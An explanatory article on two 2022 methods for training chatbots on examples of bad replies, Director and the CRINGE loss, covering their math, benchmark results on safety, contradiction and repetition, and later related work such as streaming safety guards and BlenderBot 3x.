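# Training dialogue models on what not to say: Director and the CRINGE loss

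## Why does ordinary training not teach a chatbot what to avoid?

Director and the CRINGE loss are two methods for training a chatbot on examples of replies it should not give. Researchers at Meta AI's FAIR laboratory and their collaborators published both in 2022. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) adds a second output layer to a language model to score every possible next word as acceptable or not. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) keeps the model's design and changes the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. Both papers predate ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. Their largest models have about 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

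Ordinary training makes no use of bad examples, even when someone has labeled them as bad. Director and the CRINGE loss both address this gap.

### Next-token prediction

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the conversation so far. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

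Training uses text that people wrote, so the developer knows which token came next at each position. The maximum-likelihood loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 3.0 when p is 0.05. Training changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the total loss, and the only way to reduce it is to make the training text more likely.

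Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in the training text, which lowers the probability of other tokens because the total must stay at 1. But the training step pushes each of the others down in proportion to the probability it already had, whether it is an insult or a good synonym. If the training text includes an abusive reply, that reply becomes more likely even if it is labeled abusive, because the loss doesn't use such labels.

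### Three faults

Arora and colleagues set out to reduce toxic, contradictory and repetitive output. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reports a toxic exchange in which a person wrote that they made fun of old people, and BlenderBot, Meta's open-source chatbot, answered "Old people are gross, I agree." *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes a bot that contradicted itself by saying it was a stay-at-home mom and then, when asked how many kids it had, replying that it had none yet. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of repetition in which a model was given the start of a passage about a crash and produced "We're going to crash" over and over.

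These faults do not all have the same origin. Toxicity comes from the training data. BlenderBot learned first from Reddit, and Xu and colleagues found that a safety classifier (a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe) flagged 16.5% of a sample of human replies from Reddit. A model that imitates Reddit well will produce unsafe replies at about the same rate.

Repetition is rare in the training data. On Wikipedia text, Welleck and colleagues found that 0.6% of four-word sequences in human continuations were repeats, compared with 44.2% in the model's continuations when it always chose the most probable token. They attributed much of the repetition to the maximum-likelihood loss, because repetition fell sharply when they changed the loss. Making models larger did not seem to fix contradiction either, since Nie and colleagues noted that it persisted in BlenderBot models of up to 9.4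 billion parameters.

### Deleting bad text, and reversing the loss on it

Deleting toxic text before training reduces unsafe replies but does not eliminate them. Xu and colleagues tried this with 400-million-parameter models, removing every Reddit example in which a classifier flagged either the reply or the message before it, which left 70% of the data. The share of unsafe replies to Reddit prompts fell from 15.9% to 5.8%. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained without insults does not learn how to respond to them, and these models often copy their input.

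They then kept the toxic messages and replaced the replies with a change of subject ("Hey do you want to talk about something else?"). After further training on ordinary chat, the best version gave unsafe replies 0.2% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the model with deleted data. Exposure to bad input therefore matters, but this method still discards the bad reply and trains the model on a good one that someone has supplied in its place. A canned change of subject works for insults, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for contradictions. Deletion can't fix repetition either, because the training data contains so little of it.

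A more direct idea is to keep the bad replies and reverse the sign of the loss on them, so that training minimizes log p instead of −log p. This lowers their probability, but log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. It is −3.0 at p = 0.05 and −6.9 at p = 0.001. Training can therefore always reduce the loss further by making an already negligible probability even smaller.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues later documented this result in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). They applied the same reversed loss to unlearning rather than to fixing a chatbot. Unlearning means making a trained model forget chosen material, in this case biographies of fictitious authors. With this loss, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero, the forgetting improved only briefly, and the output turned to gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the size of the training steps, which does not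 shrink once the model has forgotten an example.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues had already proposed a better penalty, the unlikelihood loss. For an unwanted token with probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p), which falls to zero as p does. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.05 at p = 0.05. The table compares it with the reversed loss. "Push" is the slope of the loss with respect to the token's own logit, which determines how strongly a training step lowers that logit.

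| Probability p of the bad token | Reversed loss, log p | Push, 1 − p | Unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p) | Push, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The reversed loss presses hardest when the work is already done. Unlikelihood presses hard on a likely bad token and then lets go.

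Welleck and colleagues used unlikelihood training to reduce repetition. The token-level form penalizes, at each position, tokens that have already appeared in the text, except for the true next token. In the sequence-level form, the model writes a continuation of 100 tokens and the loss penalizes every token that belongs to a repeated sequence. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training continues alongside both. Together, the two forms cut the share of four-word sequences that were repeats from 44.2% to 5.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting real text. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the old one's 82% of the time when both models used a more careful search for probable text.

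Repetition is a convenient target because a program can find the bad tokens without human help. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) extended the method to copying and, with labeled data, to contradiction. Nie and colleagues considered the evidence on contradiction preliminary because it rested on the probabilities the model assigned rather than a count of contradictions in what it wrote. Results were less favorable in *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), which tried to stop chatbots in a fantasy game from confusing themselves with the other character. Human judges found this confusion in 7.1% and 10.5% of replies from two versions trained with unlikelihood, compared with 6.5% and 7.4% from two models trained without it.

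One weakness of the formula is that it lowers the probability of one token without specifying which token should replace it. The freed probability goes mostly to tokens that were already likely, and one of those may be another insult. This weakness motivates the CRINGE loss.

Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) argued in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* that, for some faults, it is also difficult to specify which tokens are bad. They added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole text and receives a score for it. They tested this only on repetition, which it reduced further.

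### Correcting the model while it writes

The other options available in 2022 left the language model unchanged and added a classifier, a second model that can learn from both good and bad examples.

Reranking is the simplest method. The language model writes several complete replies, typically by beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial replies at each step. The classifier scores the replies and the system sends the best one. This takes little compute, but the system can only choose among the replies the model wrote, and beam search tends to produce near-copies of one reply. In the safety test by Arora and colleagues, the reranker was the same classifier that graded the results, according to their appendix, which should have been a large advantage. Even so, only 74.6% of the reranked replies passed, up from 60.7% without reranking. If the reranker always chose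 the safest candidate, then for roughly one prompt in four, none of the candidates would have passed.

Guided decoding acts earlier, changing the next-token probabilities while the reply is being generated. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of a token, given that the finished text is, say, safe, is proportional to the language model's probability for that token multiplied by the probability that the text will turn out safe if that token comes next. A classifier trained on unfinished text estimates the second probability. Each labeled example is cut off at every possible point, and each resulting piece becomes a training case with the label of the full text.

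Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the classifier estimates the chance of a safe ending at 0.1 after the first and 0.9 after the second. Multiplying the two numbers for each token gives 0.06 and 0.36. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.14 and 0.86, so the second token is now more likely.

Guiding generation with a classifier is slow because every candidate token makes a different partial text, and the classifier has to process each one. Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, which still means up to 4,000 classifications for a reply of 20 tokens, so they kept their classifiers small. Shuster and colleagues proposed PACER, a variant that needs less computation. It scores only a few candidates (the top 10, for instance) at a small share of positions, perhaps 5%, and then reranks the finished replies. In their fantasy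 game, the share of replies that confused characters fell from 6.5% to 4.3% with PACER, and to 5.6% with reranking alone.

Arora and colleagues timed all of these methods with a 300-million-parameter classifier and a 400-million-parameter chatbot. On the safety task, the chatbot alone took 0.23 seconds per reply and the reranker took 0.25. FUDGE took 1.99 seconds, even though it scored only 10 tokens per step, and PACER took 3.73. On the contradiction task, FUDGE and PACER both took more than 7 seconds. Oddly, PACER was slower than FUDGE, the method it was meant to speed up, possibly because of the settings. The classifier also takes up memory, and a larger one would need more memory and time. To address this, Director puts the classifier inside the language model.

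### The test bed

The two Meta papers share most of their tests, so their results are easier to compare than is usual in this field. The main model is a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. Arora and colleagues repeated the safety test at 3 billion parameters, and Adolphs and colleagues also tested open-ended conversation with a 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2.

The safety test prompts the chatbot with abusive comments from Wikipedia discussions, a collection called WikiToxic. The chatbot replies to each comment as if a conversation partner had written it, and its score is the share of replies that a classifier labels safe. Xu and colleagues had warned that such scores make a system look safer than it is if the system uses the same classifier internally.

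The contradiction data come from DECODE. To build it, Nie and colleagues showed crowdworkers part of a dialogue and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. They collected 17,713 such dialogues. The 4,121 in which three other workers all agreed there was a contradiction went into the validation and test sets. A second classifier does the grading.

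Only the Director paper covers repetition, and for this it uses GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model, rather than BlenderBot. It measures repetition by counting sequences of one to five tokens that already occurred in the output or the prompt.

A chatbot could pass the safety and contradiction tests by giving the same bland answer to everything. To catch this, both papers also report generation F1 on ConvAI2, a set of conversations between crowdworkers who played assigned characters. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, define F1 as twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the human reply, and recall is the share of the human's words that occur in the model's reply.

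In the safety test of Arora and colleagues, the untreated BlenderBot scored 0.159 for word overlap with the human's reply. A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad replies, because a message can have many good replies with no words in common. If the human wrote "I live with my two cats", then "I have two dogs at home" scores 0.33 for sharing "I" and "two", and "No pets, sadly" scores 0. The measure is also easy to fool. Dinan and colleagues found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" beat every entrant in their competition. This string of common words scored 0.205 on the validation set, the one Arora and colleagues used.

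An F1 near 0.16 is therefore no evidence that a chatbot is sensible or interesting, and a difference between 0.155 and 0.159 is no reason to prefer one method to another. A large drop is meaningful, however. When an early version of Xu and colleagues' subject-changing model began to change the subject far too often, its F1 fell from 0.153 to 0.072.

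## How does Director steer a reply word by word, and how well did it work?

Director multiplies a language model's probability by a classifier's, as FUDGE does, but it gets both from a single model. Written out in full, Bayes' rule gives:

P(token | text, acceptable) = P(token | text) × P(acceptable | text + token) ÷ P(acceptable | text)

The divisor is the same for every candidate, so it drops out when the program rescales the results to sum to 1.

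### Two heads on one transformer

The language model is a transformer, the standard type of neural network for text. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 1,024 entries in the 400-million-parameter chatbot. The last layer, called the language-modeling head, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by a row gives that token's logit.

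Arora and colleagues added a second layer of the same size, the classifier head. It also produces one logit z per token, but each logit goes through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), instead of softmax. The sigmoid outputs are independent and don't have to sum to 1 as softmax outputs do, so a hundred tokens can each have a 0.9 probability of being acceptable.

This design avoids most of the extra computation in FUDGE, which runs a classifier on every candidate. Director's classifier head has a row for each token in the vocabulary, so one multiplication scores them all without passing each candidate through the transformer. This takes no more computation than the language-modeling head does. Because the transformer reads from left to right, Director can also reuse its work on earlier tokens.

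Training alternates between ordinary text, which contributes the usual next-token loss, L_LM, and labeled text, which contributes a classifier loss, L_class. L_class is −ln of the probability that the classifier head gave to the correct label. If the head gives a token a 0.9 chance of being acceptable, the loss is 0.11 when the token comes from a good reply and 2.30 when it comes from a bad one. The joint loss is L_LM + γL_class, where γ (gamma) sets the weight of the classifier loss, and both terms update the shared transformer.

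For safety, each label covers a whole message, so every token in an abusive message counts as bad, including "the" and "people". The classifier head has to learn from many examples which tokens make a message abusive. Most of the safety data consists of single messages with no reply, so the researchers used each of these messages as both the context and the reply.

At each position, a labeled example trains only the classifier head's output for the token that occurs there. The other outputs could drift to arbitrary values. Explicit label normalization, an optional addition, penalizes the squared difference between each of these other outputs and 0.5. Tokens that the classifier head scores equally keep the relative probabilities the language model gave them.

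### The decoding rule

When Director writes, the probability of each token is

P(token) = P_LM(token) × P_class(token)^γ ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of the products over the vocabulary. The value of γ here can differ from the one in training. With γ = 0, Director is an ordinary language model. The table works through a vocabulary of three tokens, in which the language model's favorite is an insult.

| Token | P_LM | P_class | Result at γ = 1 | Result at γ = 5 |
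|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.00003 |
| First alternative | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Second alternative | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

At γ = 1, the insult has a one in seven chance of being chosen, which is high when a reply has many tokens. At γ = 5, the chance is about one in 40,000. The probabilities of the two alternatives stay at a ratio of three to one because the classifier head scores them equally.

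Arora and colleagues used γ = 5 for safety, 1 for contradiction and 0.8 for repetition. In the safety experiments, a higher γ made replies safer but steadily lowered generation F1, which measures word overlap with human replies.

### Safety and contradiction

Director had the highest score on both tests. The percentages below are the share of replies the grading classifiers accepted, and the last two columns refer to the safety test.

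| Method | Safe | Not contradictory | Generation F1 | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated chatbot | 60.7% | 77.0% | 0.159 | 0.23 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 87.0% | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 88.0% | 0.154 | 1.99 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 91.5% | 0.155 | 3.73 |
| Director | 90.3% | 92.1% | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Director with label normalization | 93.3% | 94.2% | 0.158 | 0.29 |
| Director with frozen language model | 77.5% | 91.4% | 0.157 | 0.52 |

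The safety result is the stronger of the two. Director beat the next-best method by about 16 points, and it also raised the share of safe replies from 56.1% to 86.2% in a chatbot with 3 billion parameters.

On the contradiction task, plain Director beat PACER by only 0.6 points. Some of that lead probably came from the choice of settings, which the researchers made using the validation data, where Director scored around 97%. Director's practical advantage on this task is speed. It took 0.19 seconds per reply, about the same as the untreated chatbot and far less than FUDGE or PACER.

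The frozen version leaves the language model unchanged and trains only the classifier head. This would suit a developer who already has a finished chatbot, but it lost about 43% of the safety gain. Arora and colleagues concluded that the classifier is weaker when training cannot adjust the shared layers. In preliminary experiments, adding layers to the classifier head improved its accuracy but used more memory and reduced speed. The frozen version's time of 0.52 seconds is odd because it does the same computation as the others, so small differences in the timings may reflect reply length or hardware.

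### What people thought of the replies

People also judged replies to 150 abusive prompts. They rated 107 of Director's replies safe (about 71%), compared with 54 of the untreated chatbot's (36%). Both rates are well below the classifier's 90% and 61%. Sampling error with 150 replies is only 7 or 8 points either way, which is too small to explain the difference.

Human judgments confirmed the improvement and put it at 35 points, slightly more than the classifier found. But people still judged nearly three in ten of Director's replies unsafe, compared with the classifier's one in ten. People preferred Director's reply 67 times and the untreated chatbot's 17 times, with 66 ties.

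The grading classifier is a separate model, and the paper calls it independent, but the researchers trained it on the same safety datasets as Director's classifier head. The two are therefore likely to miss the same kinds of unsafe text, and Director can score well by avoiding only the kinds that those datasets cover.

Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks. The language-modeling head became slightly worse at predicting real text, presumably because it shares its layers with the classifier. Director also needs labeled data, which ordinary training does not. Its safe replies can be generic or loosely related to the prompt. One typical answer to abuse was "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings."

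### Repetition

For the repetition labels, GPT-2 Medium generated continuations of news and web text, and a program marked each token as bad if it belonged to a repeated sequence. These labels are more precise than the safety labels because they apply to individual tokens.

The paper's repetition score gives more weight to longer repeats. Untreated GPT-2 scored 74.75, and the best version of Director scored 20.50. Token-level unlikelihood training scored 32.08. The sequence-level form had the lowest score, 16.30, and a slightly higher generation F1 than Director (0.119 against 0.115), but Director has the advantage that the model doesn't have to keep generating new text during training. A simple rule that forbids any three-token sequence from occurring twice scored 20.99 without any training.

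Director's gain came partly from its shorter continuations, which averaged about 30 tokens, compared with 51 for GPT-2, and so had less room for repeats. When the researchers fixed the length at 52 tokens, one version of Director scored 35.95, still less than half of GPT-2's score.

Text that avoids repetition can still be false. Given the headline "Canadian woman survives 3 days stranded in car on Iowa mud road", GPT-2 copied it over and over, while Director wrote a fluent news item in which the woman had died.

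### Learning from users' feedback

These tests used existing datasets or automatic labels, but *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) tried Director on labels that people gave while talking to a chatbot. Its dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), contains more than 14,000 dialogues. Crowdworkers asked a chatbot with internet search for help with a task, such as finding small dog breeds that suit people with allergies. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it was not, they described the problem and supplied a better search query, a relevant passage from the search results or a better reply.

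The study compared three ways to use binary feedback, meaning the good/bad labels alone. For reranking, the researchers trained a reward model on the labels to score candidate replies. Reward-based learning used the same reward model to pick the best candidates, then fine-tuned the chatbot to imitate them. Director used the labels to train its classifier head. Reward-based learning is simpler than full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so the comparison does not show how Director would do against RLHF.

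The table gives the share of replies that crowdworkers marked as good, for two Meta chatbots of about 3 billion parameters.

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good/bad labels, reward-based learning | 36.4% | not reported |
| Good/bad labels, reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good/bad labels, Director | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by users | 40.3% | 52.2% |
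| Corrections to separate steps, including search | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Director with good/bad labels and step corrections | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Director made the best use of the good/bad labels, but it led the other two methods by less than 2 points. The study tested statistical significance only against the chatbots without feedback. Crowdworkers also rated each whole conversation out of 5, and Director with good/bad labels did not improve these ratings. BlenderBot 2 scored 3.07 with Director and 3.09 without it, while SeeKeR scored 3.48 with Director and 3.52 without it.

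The last row of the table is more impressive, because combining step corrections with "bad" labels beat using either alone. The corrections train the language-modeling head on good examples, while the labels train the classifier head. Binary labels are much easier to collect than corrections. Xu and colleagues point out that their crowdworkers were paid, and that asking the public for detailed feedback might drive people away.

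### Token-level classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test Director and try to improve it. In *ECO Decoding*, Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) used it to give replies a chosen emotion or purpose, such as happiness or asking a question. They froze the language model and trained only the classifiers. With a 176-million-parameter chatbot, Director produced the requested emotion 79.9% of the time and the requested purpose 71.0% of the time, compared with 77.0% and 41.1% for FUDGE. Freezing the language model therefore doesn't always make Director ineffective, although they did not test an unfrozen version.

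Their new method replaces the fixed γ with one that changes at each token. When the language model gives one token a much higher probability than the others, often because grammar requires it, the model's probabilities get more weight. The classifier is weighted the same way. This raised Director's emotion score by 2.9 points in the small chatbot but by only 0.2 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

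Most of the other recent work uses only half of Director's design. Some systems adjust next-token probabilities but take the scores from a separate model, an approach called reward-guided decoding. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which multiplies the language model's probability by e^(w × reward), where w is a weight. This is exactly Director's rule if the reward is ln P_class and w is γ. In the methods that *UniARM* (2026) reviews and extends, the reward model is itself a language model, and its next-token log-probabilities serve as rewards. This reward model can steer a large model without changing it.

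Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, examined what a model loses by scoring all candidates at once. They started with a 2023 method that runs the reward model once per candidate, and built a version that scores the whole vocabulary in one run, using a hidden state and a fixed set of numbers for each token. This limits how finely the scores can depend on context. For example, a long list of permitted and forbidden names can exceed the limit if each last name is acceptable only after certain first names. The same limit applies to the logits of Director's classifier head.

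The limit did not matter for toxicity and sentiment. The fast version matched the slow one when trained to imitate the slow one's scores, and was slightly less fluent when trained directly on the labeled data. Troshin and colleagues also pushed the scores of randomly chosen tokens toward a neutral value, much as label normalization does, and found that this made the text more fluent.

Classifiers on a language model's internal layers, the other half of Director's design, are now used to detect unsafe text. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) puts a safety classifier beside the chatbot's own language-modeling head. The layout closely resembles Director's, though the paper does not cite Director. Unlike Director, ShieldHead scores the text already written rather than the candidates for the next token, so it can flag unsafe text but does not choose a better word. An 8-billion-parameter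 model needs 48 milliseconds for each token, and ShieldHead adds 0.4 milliseconds. A five-layer classifier did about 5 points better than a single-layer one, which fits the preliminary finding of Arora and colleagues. *SafeSpec* (2026) and *AERIC* (2026) also read a chatbot's hidden states while it writes.

Other detectors, or guards, are separate models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), reads each token as the chatbot produces it and raises a flag after two consecutive bad tokens. Its training labels are more precise than Director's safety labels. To find where an unsafe reply goes wrong, the researchers cut it off at each token, had several models continue it, and looked for the first point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A large language model then checked the result. In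 tests, about 86% of the guard's first flags fell in the sentence people had marked as the first bad one.

A guard can also change what the user sees if the program deletes the flagged text and has the chatbot try again. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter chatbot and raised its share of safe replies from 47.5% to 85.7%. The user waited for an extra 70 tokens on average.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found that such a guard could predict the label from the user's prompt and ignore the reply, because 98% of the unsafe replies in their first training set were harmful from the first token. When they gave their guard pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on about 106,000 replies designed to correct such errors and averaged the old and new models. The average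 F1 (here a measure of classification accuracy, not word overlap) on six safety benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

Director's safety data allowed a similar shortcut, because most messages served as both context and reply, and the label could be predicted from the context alone. A guard that relies on the prompt flags harmless replies, but if Director's classifier head gave every candidate token the same low score, the reply would be unaffected, because dividing by Z cancels any factor that all candidates share. Replies became safer as γ rose, so the classifier head must have learned to distinguish between tokens.

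## How does the CRINGE loss train on bad replies, and what happened in a deployed chatbot?

The CRINGE loss changes only the training, so the finished chatbot keeps its original design and speed, whereas Director needs a second output layer and uses it for every token it writes. The name stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". "Contrastive" means the loss compares each bad token with a better one, and "iterative" means the chatbot trains again on its own newly labeled replies.

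### One token of a bad reply

The idea of comparing tokens comes from work on repetition. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, trained GPT-2 to score the true next token above the 60 tokens before it, which the model might wrongly repeat. This lowered the share of four-token sequences that were repeats from 50.9% to 0.8%, while token-level unlikelihood training lowered it to 33.9%. But the method requires the correct next token, and a label marking a reply as bad doesn't provide one.

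Adolphs and colleagues take the replacement from the model itself. For each token in a bad reply, training goes through four steps:

1. The model reads the conversation and the bad reply up to that point, and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The program takes the k tokens with the highest logits, leaving out the bad token. In the experiments, k was 5.
3. It picks one of these at random, favoring the more probable ones. This token is the alternative.
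4. It computes the loss ln(1 + e^(s_neg − s_pos)), where s_neg is the bad token's logit and s_pos is the alternative's.

Good replies contribute the standard maximum-likelihood loss. The total loss is this plus α times the CRINGE loss, and the researchers tried values of α from 0.5 to 5.

Suppose the bad token has a logit of 3 and the alternative has a logit of 2. The loss is ln(1 + e), or 1.31. Its slope is 0.73, so a training step pushes the bad token's logit down and the alternative's logit up, each with that strength. If the bad token's logit were −1 instead, the strength would be only about 0.05. Like unlikelihood, the CRINGE loss has little effect once the bad token is well below the alternative.

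### How it differs from unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training pushes a bad token down with a strength equal to the token's probability, p. The CRINGE loss pushes it down with a strength of p ÷ (p + q), where q is the probability of the alternative token, so the strength depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Bad token, p | Alternative, q | Unlikelihood push | CRINGE push |
|---|---|---|---|
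| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The two methods differ most in the second row. When many tokens are plausible, a bad token with a probability of 0.05 can be as likely as any other. Unlikelihood training pushes its probability down only weakly, while CRINGE pushes ten times as hard.

The methods also differ in which tokens they promote. Jiang and colleagues object that unlikelihood raises irrelevant tokens, those neither correct nor specifically unwanted. This is true, but it raises unlikely tokens only slightly, because it raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.6, a polite word 0.3, a second insult 0.09 and a nonsense word 0.01. Unlikelihood pushes the first insult's logit down with a strength of 0.6. It pushes the polite word's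 logit up with a strength of 0.45, the second insult's with 0.135 and the nonsense word's with 0.015, a thirtieth of the push on the polite word.

These pushes differ from those of the reversed loss, log p, only in overall size. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes how a single step on the reversed loss moves most of the probability taken from the bad token to whichever token was already the most likely, which is known as the squeezing effect.

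The objection is stronger when training penalizes several tokens at the same position, as it does for repetition, because each penalty raises the probabilities of the other unwanted tokens. If two of them have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the second probability rises overall. Jiang and colleagues also found that unlikelihood training with larger steps produced strings such as "blind blind blind". But a bad reply has only one unwanted token per position, so the penalties can't offset each other this way.

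CRINGE raises only the alternative it picks, so it is unlikely to promote nonsense, but it can still promote the second insult. With k = 2 in the example above, the program would pick that insult 23% of the time and push it up with a strength of 0.87. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the model is already good enough to supply reasonable alternatives.

### Training on the chatbot's own replies

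After the first round of training, the chatbot replies to the original training prompts. A classifier trained on the original labels marks each reply as good or bad. The researchers then add the labeled replies to the data and train the chatbot again. People could label the replies instead, but that would cost more. The second round helps because the new bad examples are mistakes the chatbot still makes.

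The table shows results for the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot. The middle column comes from a second safety grader, Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

| Method | Safe | Safe (Perspective API) | Not contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated chatbot | 59.4% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 94.7% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
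| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% |

After one round, CRINGE was about as safe as Director and clearly safer than unlikelihood. In the safety test, none of the trained models in the table lost word overlap with human replies. On the contradiction task, CRINGE's generation F1 was 0.184, compared with 0.174 for Director.

The researchers also built a version of Director whose classifier reuses the language-modeling head's logits and adds only two parameters. This version scored 94.4% on the safety test, so most of Director's gain there doesn't seem to require a separate layer.

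The third test used the FITS feedback data. Generation F1 was 0.149 for the untreated chatbot, 0.175 for unlikelihood and 0.178 for CRINGE. The difference between the two methods is too small to favor either. The second round did not improve CRINGE's average. F1 rose from 0.175 to 0.180 on topics in the training data but fell from 0.184 to 0.178 on new ones. The model also became worse at predicting human replies on new topics. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted, meaning it adapted too closely to its training data.

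### The classifier that labeled also graded

The 99.9% safety score is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the classifier that labeled replies for the second round of training also scored the replies in the test. If it labels some kind of unsafe reply as safe, the second round trains the chatbot to give such replies, and the test counts them as safe.

The Perspective API provides a separate check because it was not used in training. Its scores rose from 97.5% to 99.9% after the second round, which confirms that the round helped. Director scored 100.0%, however, so this check does not confirm that CRINGE is safer than Director. Both graders are programs, and the paper reports no human ratings. People had rated far fewer of Director's replies safe than the classifier did, so the true figure for CRINGE is probably well below 99.9% too.

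Some of the safe replies are also evasive. The chatbot answered one obscene message by saying it was sorry the person felt that way and adding, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." In all three contradiction examples in the paper, the two-round model ends its reply with a question, which is an easy way to avoid a contradiction.

### BlenderBot 3x

Meta next used the CRINGE loss on a public chatbot. BlenderBot 3, which had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet, opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used about 228,000 of these conversations to train its successor, BlenderBot 3x.

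Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and did each for about 2% of replies. Their feedback was unreliable. Crowdworkers judged 90% of the liked replies to be good, but also 53% of the replies that users had marked nonsensical and 46% of those marked inappropriate. Many users were hostile or testing the chatbot's limits. In about a quarter of conversations, a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages.

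The researchers therefore trained a reward model to label replies good or bad, using about 94,000 user reactions, 23,000 crowdworker judgments and several existing safety datasets. On test messages where three crowdworkers all agreed, it matched their verdict 87.5% of the time. The researchers then trained BlenderBot 3 in the ordinary way on replies labeled good and with the CRINGE loss on those labeled bad.

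The full-sized model went through three rounds. A safety classifier also labeled the replies, and the researchers dropped good examples that came from users who had written unsafe messages. After the first round, they found the reward model was missing some obvious faults, so they added rules to catch repeated phrases and poor punctuation. They also began discarding labels with less than 80% confidence.

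Crowdworkers then judged replies to a sample of 213 conversations. They rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the first, second and third rounds of training. Users of the public site also liked more of the new model's replies (3.47%, up from 2.12%) and disliked slightly fewer (1.40%, down from 1.63%).

This is better evidence than the classifier scores, because people did the grading. But the crowdworkers' sample contained only safe conversations, so the evaluation doesn't test how the model handles abuse. It also can't separate the effect of the bad replies from that of the good ones.

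For that, Xu and colleagues ran smaller experiments on a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3. The reward-model score below is the share of replies the reward model labeled good, and F1 compares replies with reference replies written by members of the lab.

| Feedback used in training | Reward-model score | Generation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 0.165 |
| Users' thumbs up and down, without a reward model | 85.1% | 0.152 |
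| Good replies only, labeled by the reward model | 90.3% | 0.166 |
| Good and bad replies, labeled by the reward model | 90.4% | 0.175 |
| Good and bad replies, two rounds | 94.5% | 0.178 |

Good replies alone produced nearly all of the first-round gain in the reward-model score, and adding bad replies raised the score by another 0.1 points. The reward model was again used for both labeling and grading, so F1 is the more independent measure. It rose from 0.1664 to 0.1748. F1 is a rough measure, but the bad replies seem to have helped a little.

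### What happened when the chatbot learned only what not to say

Training on good and bad replies did not make the 3-billion-parameter chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the original model gave safe replies 64.2% of the time and the new one 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model covers many qualities besides safety, and that some of the replies it labeled good may have been unsafe.

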